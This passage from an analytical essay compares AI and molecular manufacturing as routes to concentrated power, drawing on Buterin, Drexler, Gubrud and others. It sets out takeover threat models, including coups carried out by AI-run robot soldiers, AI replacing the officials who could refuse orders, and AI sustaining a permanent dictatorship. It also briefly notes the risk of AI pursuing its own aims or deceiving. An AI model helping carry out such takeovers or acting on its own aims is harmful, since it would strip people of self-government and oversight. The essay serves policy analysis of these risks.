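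The figures are less useful for judging some of the other dangers. Most of the leading companies have been American, so a change of leader may not alter the balance between countries. The figures for open models are more informative about that balance, since many of the best come from China. But anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and a government with a million copies of a slightly worse model may be far more powerful than a laboratory with a hundred copies of the best. The index also leaves out systems that companies haven't released.

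Short leads in AI also don't protect a country whose robot soldiers obey one person. A president who commands such soldiers doesn't need the world's best AI, only soldiers good enough to win at home, and a coup can be over in a day. The Epoch AI figures are therefore evidence mainly against a takeover through exclusive access to the best AI, and much weaker evidence against one carried out by robot soldiers loyal to one person.

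Whether leads will stay short depends largely on how much AI speeds up research. The leading laboratories reported in 2026 that AI was doing a growing share of their research. If that made progress ten times faster, a company four months ahead could make forty months' worth of ordinary progress before its rival reached the point where the leader began to speed up. The rival might then speed up too, but it would face a much stronger opponent.

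However, AI doing a growing share of the work does not translate directly into faster progress. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the pace would only double. If AI did 90%, the pace would rise at most tenfold. The gain would be smaller if experiments had to wait for computing power, or if AI did work that people would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic, one of the laboratories that reported the growing share, found no sustained doubling of its pace caused by AI.

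Anthropic was measuring its own progress, and its finding could soon be out of date. For now, the finding suggests that self-improvement has not produced the runaway lead that Buterin and Forethought fear. It does not rule out a smaller acceleration, which could still lengthen leads if one company gained more than the others.

### Whether AI will spread like earlier technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the idea that AI needs an exception. They compared AI to electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after they had rearranged their buildings and trained their workers to use many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread in the same way, with delays between a new method, a useful product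 and widespread adoption. They expected the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

They also distinguished an AI's ability from its power. A very capable system can do little unless people give it money, equipment or authority, and they thought people would have good reasons to limit all three. They expected more and more human work to consist of supervising machines. If they are right, other companies and governments will usually have time to adapt, and power will not shift suddenly.

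Narayanan and Kapoor thought that trying to restrict AI to a few trusted developers could produce the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. They preferred to make society more resilient and let many people have the technology. Buterin reached a similar conclusion about open models, though he takes superintelligence much more seriously than they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but seizing power may not require the whole economy to change. An AI laboratory can adopt its own inventions immediately. An army under threat may accept risks that a hospital would not, and a president could order a few agencies to adopt a system without waiting for thousands of businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so their argument does not cover the military, the institution that matters most in a coup or a war.

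Their point about authority is harder to answer. Someone has to buy the robot soldiers, decide whose orders they follow and dismiss the people they replace, and each decision gives legislators, judges and officers a chance to object. Forethought's proposals depend on these officials using those chances. If most of these decisions were spread over twenty years of peace, officials would have many opportunities to correct a mistake. In a race with a rival power, the same decisions might take a few months, and anyone who objected could be accused of helping the enemy.

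## Whether the same reason applies to mature molecular manufacturing

Early writers on molecular manufacturing compared it with AI and thought the two dangers were much alike. Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* that states could use advanced AI "to similar ends" as assemblers. Gubrud went further in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He thought most of his points followed from advanced AI alone, so states might face essentially the same dilemmas even if assemblers never worked.

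Gubrud used "advanced AI" to mean systems that could replace a human brain in almost any part of industry or war, from running a mine to planning a battle. They would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He thought such systems would matter because people, rather than materials or technology, limit what factories and armies can do. During the Cold War, even weapons engineers who believed the enemy was evil got tired, made mistakes and went home to rest. People also resist being sent into senseless wars. An AI would not need rest, and its owner could copy it instead of spending twenty years educating each new one. A fully automated war machine could go into action "without delay or resistance".

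Gubrud thought the worst case would probably be AI and molecular manufacturing arriving together, or AI arriving first. AI would speed up the design of molecular machines, and assemblers could build far more powerful computers for the AI. In his account, AI removes the limit that people place on a state's power, and molecular manufacturing removes the limit that ordinary factories place on it. A fair comparison has to consider these two effects separately.

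### How each technology borrows from the other

Comparing the dangers of AI and molecular manufacturing is only useful if both technologies are mature. A mature nanofactory looks far more dangerous than today's AI, while worrying about molecular manufacturing looks silly if we compare a superintelligence with the eighteen carbon atoms placed in Ottawa. But writers have rarely described either technology in its mature form without assuming some of the other.

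Molecular manufacturing, as people imagined it in the 1980s and 1990s, already involved some AI. The armies and police forces needed it, although the factories did not. Drexler's assembler followed instructions on a tape, and Gubrud described full automation as something that advanced AI would add. But Gubrud also imagined oceans full of tiny machines that fought on their own, and he thought a programmable germ would be useless against an enemy who "doesn't depend on people to run his war machine". Drexler imagined a police state in which machines listened to everyone's conversations. Software can now transcribe speech well, so if a nanofactory were built today, some of the AI that Drexler and Gubrud imagined would already exist.

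Descriptions of AI often assume very fast factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) counts nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial boom driven by AI. In stories where AI leads to a vast robot army, much of the danger comes from the factories that built the army.

The table separates the two. "Mature AI" here means software that can do any job in industry, government or an army as well as people can, and more cheaply.

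| Task | Molecular manufacturing run by people | Mature AI with ordinary factories | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design weapons | People, with prototypes in hours | Machines, with prototypes in weeks or months | Machines, with prototypes in hours |
| Multiply production | Doubles in hours or days, if power allows | Doubles in roughly a year | Doubles in hours or days, if power allows |
| Operate and command weapons | People, helped by present-day software | Machines | Machines |
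| Police a population | People, with very cheap sensors | Machines, with ordinary cameras | Machines, with very cheap sensors |

The one-year estimate comes from *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note that assumes abundant AI labour and current physical technology. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### Getting far ahead

A factory can copy itself only if its makers have mastered every necessary reaction. A laboratory that has mastered all but one cannot build such a factory, so the leader could have thousands of tonnes of machinery while a rival with almost the same skills had none. AI has no obvious threshold of this kind. The second-best model can usually do most of what the best one can, and leads have so far been short.

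However, AI can help to design better AI. People still have to invent a better nanofactory, however many nanofactories they own, whereas a thousand copies of a capable AI might design a better AI themselves. A lead in the number of factories shrinks once the leader runs short of power or materials, but a lead in design can keep growing as long as there are improvements to find.

Drexler, a senior research fellow at RAND Europe who studies the geopolitics of AI (*About the Author*), now doubts that anyone should count on such a lead. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he argued that states cannot know what their rivals have developed or stolen, or when a new method will reduce the computing power needed. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

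Theft could erase a lead in molecular manufacturing even faster, because a stolen nanofactory could make more nanofactories from ordinary feedstock and power, while a stolen AI model is useless without computers to run it. Still, Drexler allowed that differences in AI capability could eventually grow so large that one side might dominate the other. Neither technology is clearly more likely to let someone get far ahead. A lead in molecular manufacturing would probably appear more suddenly than one in AI, but it might not last as long.

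### Turning a lead into military force

Nanofactories could make weapons directly, while an AI with ordinary factories would have to wait for them to build its robots. In the meantime, the AI could attack computer networks or plan better campaigns for existing forces, but its owner's rivals might have years to watch the new army grow.

Without AI, though, the owner of the nanofactories may not have enough soldiers to supervise its weapons. In the earlier calculation, a state with a day's lead had about 340,000 tonnes of new equipment, enough for 340 million one-kilogram drones. If one soldier could supervise ten drones, the state would need 34 million soldiers, about 26 times as many as the United States has on active duty. Many weapons need far less supervision. Mines and guided missiles work without pilots, and existing image-recognition software could steer drones towards obvious targets.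 The shortage would be worse for tasks that need judgement, such as searching a city for hidden weapons.

It is still uncertain whether artificial general intelligence or molecular manufacturing could defeat nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether artificial general intelligence would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction. Drexler warns that technical ability rarely translates directly into military advantage. He notes that tanks, strategic bombing and radar all performed in unexpected ways when militaries first used them. A swarm of untested drones from a nanofactory could also perform unexpectedly.

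The most thorough attempt to weigh the good and bad effects of molecular manufacturing is more optimistic about its military uses. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, wrote its total value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The terms stand for general wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, AI, space travel and everything else. Umbrello and Baum judged whether each was likely to be good or bad for humanity and roughly how large it might be, but did not put numbers on any of them.

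Umbrello and Baum thought that writers had exaggerated the danger of an arms race. By their count, only ten of about two hundred countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those raced without limit. Most states have been moving towards precise weapons that kill fewer bystanders. If molecular manufacturing made these cheap, Russia and the United States might feel able to give up their nuclear arsenals, which would remove the risk of a nuclear winter. But terrorists and rogue states could build powerful arsenals that were easy to hide. Umbrello and Baum tentatively expected the overall military effect to be good, because few people want to cause global destruction and better sensors might help catch those who do.

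The historical evidence is not very reassuring about precise weapons. A country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from another hundred warheads, which may be why Britain and France never tried to match the superpowers. But another million precise drones might allow a country to disarm its enemy, so it would have more reason to keep building them.

Nuclear disarmament also carries a risk when one country may gain a decisive advantage, because nuclear weapons are the main thing that might stop the first owner of nanofactories from conquering everyone else. If states replaced them with precise weapons, they would be safer from nuclear winter but more exposed to whichever state had the fastest factories. Umbrello and Baum acknowledged that their sum leaves out connections between its terms. The sum therefore cannot show how better weapons, surveillance and AI might together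 give one government far more power than any of them would separately.

### Ruling without other people's cooperation

AI differs most from molecular manufacturing in how far it could reduce a ruler's dependence on other people, which is central to Buterin's argument. Nanofactories would replace workers and taxpayers, but a ruler would still need soldiers, police and officials.

Rulers who live on oil money are already in something like this position. Muammar Gaddafi did not depend on ordinary Libyans' taxes, but when soldiers in Benghazi changed sides in February 2011, he lost control of much of eastern Libya within days. A nanofactory would have given those soldiers better rifles, but they could still have changed sides.

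However, a ruler with nanofactories might need fewer supporters. If tiny sensors let one police officer watch a thousand times as many people, the ruler could manage with a small force, choose its members carefully and pay them well. But even a small, well-paid guard can turn on its ruler, as the Praetorian Guard did when it murdered several of the Roman emperors it was supposed to protect.

Machines that did the guards' work could remove that danger, if their owner could trust them. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that the owner could, because people can organize very capable AI much as they organize large projects. Competing systems would propose plans and criticize one another's work, people would choose between the plans, and other systems would carry out limited tasks. Drexler presents this as a way to use superintelligent AI without letting it pursue aims of its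 own. But the same arrangement could work just as well for a dictator, since only a few people have to make the choices.

People would have to give these systems authority, and officials could refuse. That is a real obstacle, but a government has to overcome it only once, whereas a ruler who depends on human soldiers has to keep them loyal continually.

### Making the lead permanent

Umbrello and Baum thought the worst use of surveillance would be to support an oppressive world government. Without competitors, such a government would be difficult to remove. They cite Bostrom, who suggested in 2006 that molecular manufacturing could help hostile groups create such a government. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought this unlikely as long as enough others had the technology and could resist. Caplan's condition is not met in the situation Drexler described, where the leader stops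 everyone else from obtaining the technology.

Keeping nanofactories from everyone else forever would be difficult, because a single smuggled factory could make copies of itself. A monopoly on AI may be easier to protect, because rebels who stole a model would still need a great many advanced chips, which only a few very expensive factories can make. Rebels with nanofactories might be able to make their own computers, so molecular manufacturing could weaken a monopoly on AI.

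To last, a dictatorship also has to outlive its founder. Medicine based on molecular machines might keep a ruler alive much longer, but it would not stop his generals from plotting, and his heirs might quarrel after his death. AI systems could keep following his instructions after that, and if Drexler is right about how people can build them, they would have no ambitions of their own. This is a strong reason to expect AI to make a dictatorship more durable.

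Gubrud thought space settlements would eventually be too far away for any reasonable first strike, and molecular manufacturing would make them much cheaper. But he dismissed the hope of escaping into space before a war as fantasy, because attackers might target the settlers first. A world government that already controlled the factories could also decide who could leave.

### Giving the technology to everyone

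If many people had these technologies, no one could easily dominate the rest, but some would use the technologies to kill. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI systems skilled at hacking and virology will make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophes. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours lists a similar danger for molecular manufacturing, which might let people make things as destructive as nuclear weapons or pandemic diseases without anyone else's agreement.

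An AI that explains how to make a disease still leaves its user with a lot of laboratory work, while an unrestricted nanofactory could make the weapon. In this respect, spreading molecular manufacturing looks more dangerous than spreading AI. But a sealed nanofactory like those the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology proposed might give people useful goods without giving them weapons.

AI companies already do something similar when they keep a model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet. The company can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. It loses this control once people download the model, just as the Center would lose control of a factory once someone broke its seal. In both cases, whoever runs the restrictions keeps the unrestricted version.

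Drexler thinks well-placed AI could "thwart anything", for example by monitoring gene synthesis everywhere and stopping people from making pandemic organisms. He admits that this much power to intervene immediately suggests a dystopia. Wide access is therefore not a complete answer for either technology, and the protections that would make it safer tend to put someone in charge.

### Drexler's case for cooperation

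In 1986 Drexler wanted the democracies to keep ahead of the Soviet Union, but he now wants the great powers to avoid betting on victory. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) expects them to compete for some time and then, late in the race, coordinate a shift towards defensive weapons that each side can inspect. He advises governments to prepare plans for this shift early, while their official policies remain competitive, so that the plans are ready when the risks become frightening.

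Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, illustrates the choice with rough payoffs:

| One country's choice | Its rival cooperates | Its rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +95 | −100 |
| Seek domination | +100 | Anything from −100 to +100 |

On these numbers alone, each country should seek domination. It gets 100 instead of 95 if its rival cooperates, and it escapes certain defeat if its rival does not. Drexler knows a country won't cooperate if it expects to lose everything when its rival cheats, so his argument depends on defences that make cheating less likely to succeed.

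Suppose cheating succeeds with probability p, and that a failed attempt and an open contest are both worth zero on average. If the rival is sincere with probability q, cooperation has the higher expected payoff when q is greater than about 1.05p. A country whose defences fail half the time would need to be about 53% sure that its rival is sincere. If they fail one time in ten, it would need to be about 11% sure. With no defences at all, cooperation would not be the better choice even if the country trusted its rival completely.

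A country that understands this might have to persuade one that does not. Drexler suggests ordinary diplomatic pressure and, where possible, warnings instead of threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A warning describes what will follow naturally from the other side's choice, such as the dangers of an unlimited arms race, while a threat promises a punishment that the threatener may not want to carry out.

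He also expects abundance to make domination less attractive. He assumes a country values each doubling of its wealth about equally. If the world's wealth grows a thousandfold and a country keeps its half, its satisfaction rises by ln(1,000), or 6.9. Seizing enough of the rest to have 90% would add only ln(1.8), or 0.6. Nanofactories could create such wealth too, so the argument applies equally well to them. It works poorly for rulers who want power more than wealth, and Drexler concedes that his payoffs may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

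Drexler expects AI to make secure software first, then better methods of inspection, then enormous productive capacity. The mass deployment of verified defences would come last, because it depends on all three. States would therefore pass through a period in which they could make huge numbers of weapons but had not yet built the defences. Drexler worried about a similar gap in 1986, between the first replicators and the first active shields. Nanofactories might shorten the gap by building defences in days, but they could build missiles just as quickly.

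In 1986 Drexler saw uncertainty as a reason for the leader to stop its rivals from catching up. By 2025 he had drawn almost the opposite conclusion, that the unpredictability of an AI race should push states towards cooperation. The two views are compatible if the leader in 1986 knows it is ahead and the competitors in 2025 don't know whether they are. A government with the first working nanofactory might feel much surer of its lead than one with a slightly better AI, although Phoenix and Treder showed how that confidence could be wrong. Drexler accepts that certainty would be dangerous with AI too, because a rival that thought it was about to lose might strike first, perhaps by exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy data centres without directly killing people.

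His case for cooperation is therefore weakest in the weeks after one country learns that its factory works, when molecular manufacturing might be most dangerous.

### Three answers

One argument for treating the two technologies equally is that if we should be especially careful about AI because it might let a few people rule everyone else permanently, we should be equally careful about anything else that might. Nanofactories would need human operators, but that would not protect foreigners very much, because a government can conquer other countries with the willing help of its own citizens, as many have. Molecular manufacturing will also probably arrive in a world that already has capable AI. The objection that the factories would lack designers and commanders assumes a future without such AI, which few people now expect.

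Fast production might matter more than better AI. In an interview for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to artificial general intelligence and still achieve industrial dominance. If that is possible, policymakers who monitor only the best AI models could miss the country that is about to dominate the others.

People who think the reason applies only in part can answer that relying on AI to command the weapons concedes their point. A state with nanofactories but no AI would still need people to design and operate the weapons and to decide when and whom to attack. Each of those people can refuse, leak the plans or join the other side. A nanofactory would give a president who wanted to stay in office illegally more weapons but no more accomplices. AI could plan the coup and act as the accomplices, and robots from ordinary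 factories would be enough, since a coup needs only a few battalions.

This seems right about seizing power at home, where the refusal of soldiers and officials has often been decisive. It is much less convincing about war between countries, because soldiers who would refuse to fire on their own parliament may be willing to disarm a foreign enemy, especially if their government tells them that the enemy is about to strike. Therefore, in domestic politics, concentration of power is a weaker reason to worry about molecular manufacturing than about AI, but in international affairs it is nearly as good a reason.

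The remaining answer is that molecular manufacturing may be just as dangerous, but AI takes priority because it is nearer. Drexler, who made molecular manufacturing famous, adds in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI may bring it about. In 1981 he proposed to reach it by designing proteins that would act as the first molecular machines. Protein design proved very difficult for forty years, until AI programs could predict and generate protein structures. Several generations of materials and devices would still have to follow, and he expects AI to determine how quickly they arrive. He concludes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", and tells readers that they can set molecular manufacturing aside for most purposes.

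If AI does most of the research, good control of AI would give governments some control over when molecular manufacturing arrives and who gets it first. Most work on AI would also be useful sooner than work on molecular manufacturing. 80,000 Hours doubts that anything people do about molecular manufacturing now would still be relevant if automated research eventually produced it.

Some writers have argued that AI should come first in any case. Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel worried that computers built by molecular manufacturing could let AI improve itself too quickly for people to train it properly. Umbrello and Baum counted this as a potentially large harm when weighing the technology's harms and benefits. Bostrom also hoped that AI could reduce the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Umbrello and Baum objected that this assumes the technology would do more harm than good without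 AI's help, which was the question they were trying to answer. Gubrud, in contrast, had preferred assemblers to come early. The argument has mostly lost its practical importance because AI is now far ahead.

AI being nearer is a good reason to spend more effort on it, but doesn't show which technology is more dangerous. The priority would change if a laboratory showed tomorrow that its factory could copy itself. AI being nearer is also a poor reason to do nothing about molecular manufacturing until then. If AI could compress decades of research into a year or two, governments would have very little time to agree on rules. 80,000 Hours reported an estimate that about one full-time equivalent was working on strategy for molecular manufacturing in 2022, and thought there should be at least two or three. Adding one or two people would take hardly any resources away from AI.

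### What follows for d/acc

Buterin could define his exception by what a technology might do. It would then cover any technology that could give one group a large and lasting lead, let the group turn that lead into force, and free it from depending on other people, provided that distributing the technology widely would not be a safe remedy. Mature AI and mature molecular manufacturing would both qualify, although nanofactories run by people would only partly free the group from depending on others. He would need a further reason to make an exception for AI alone.

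Molecular manufacturing also shows why d/acc needs such a definition. A desktop nanofactory could make missiles, and the first country to have one might conquer the rest before any family received theirs. The same machine looks like an ideal d/acc product because families could own one and use it to make air filters, water purifiers and medical equipment without a government or large company. But calling it decentralized would not help if its inventor never distributed it.

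Drexler raises another difficulty for a programme that favours defence. He thinks calling a technology defence-dominant is misleading because the result depends heavily on how much of it each side deploys. A country with enormous numbers of interceptors may be safe even if interception is difficult, but it may also be able to attack others without fearing retaliation. Buterin's preference for defensive technology works best when everyone gets the defences at roughly the same time.

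Several reasons for singling out AI still apply when it is compared with molecular manufacturing. The clearest difference is that an AI might pursue aims that nobody gave it. A nanofactory has no aims, and Umbrello and Baum thought runaway replicators too unlikely to affect their assessment much. However, the risk of an AI pursuing its own aims is Buterin's argument about extinction, and it would apply even if power were spread evenly. Drexler disputes part of this argument, saying that developers select AI for doing tasks well, whereas evolution selected animals for survival, so a very capable AI need not want to preserve itself. He still accepts that deception and badly specified goals are real risks.

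AI's ability to replace soldiers, police and officials also remains a reason to act on AI first, mainly for people worried about tyranny at home. Another reason is that AI may speed up the invention of other technologies, including the nanofactory, while a nanofactory without AI can only make what people have designed. AI also already exists, so governments can test it, measure how quickly it is improving and regulate the companies that build it, whereas nobody has shown that a nanofactory is possible. These are good reasons, but the claim that a technology might let a few people rule everyone else is not enough by itself, because it also applies to molecular manufacturing.

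An exception defined this way would not require restricting today's molecular experiments, just as Buterin's worries about superintelligence do not require banning spam filters. Governments could agree in advance that stricter rules would begin when someone built a machine that made all its own parts. A country that built such a machine might not tell the others, so governments would also need to choose an earlier warning sign, perhaps the first molecular machine that could build another tool like itself.
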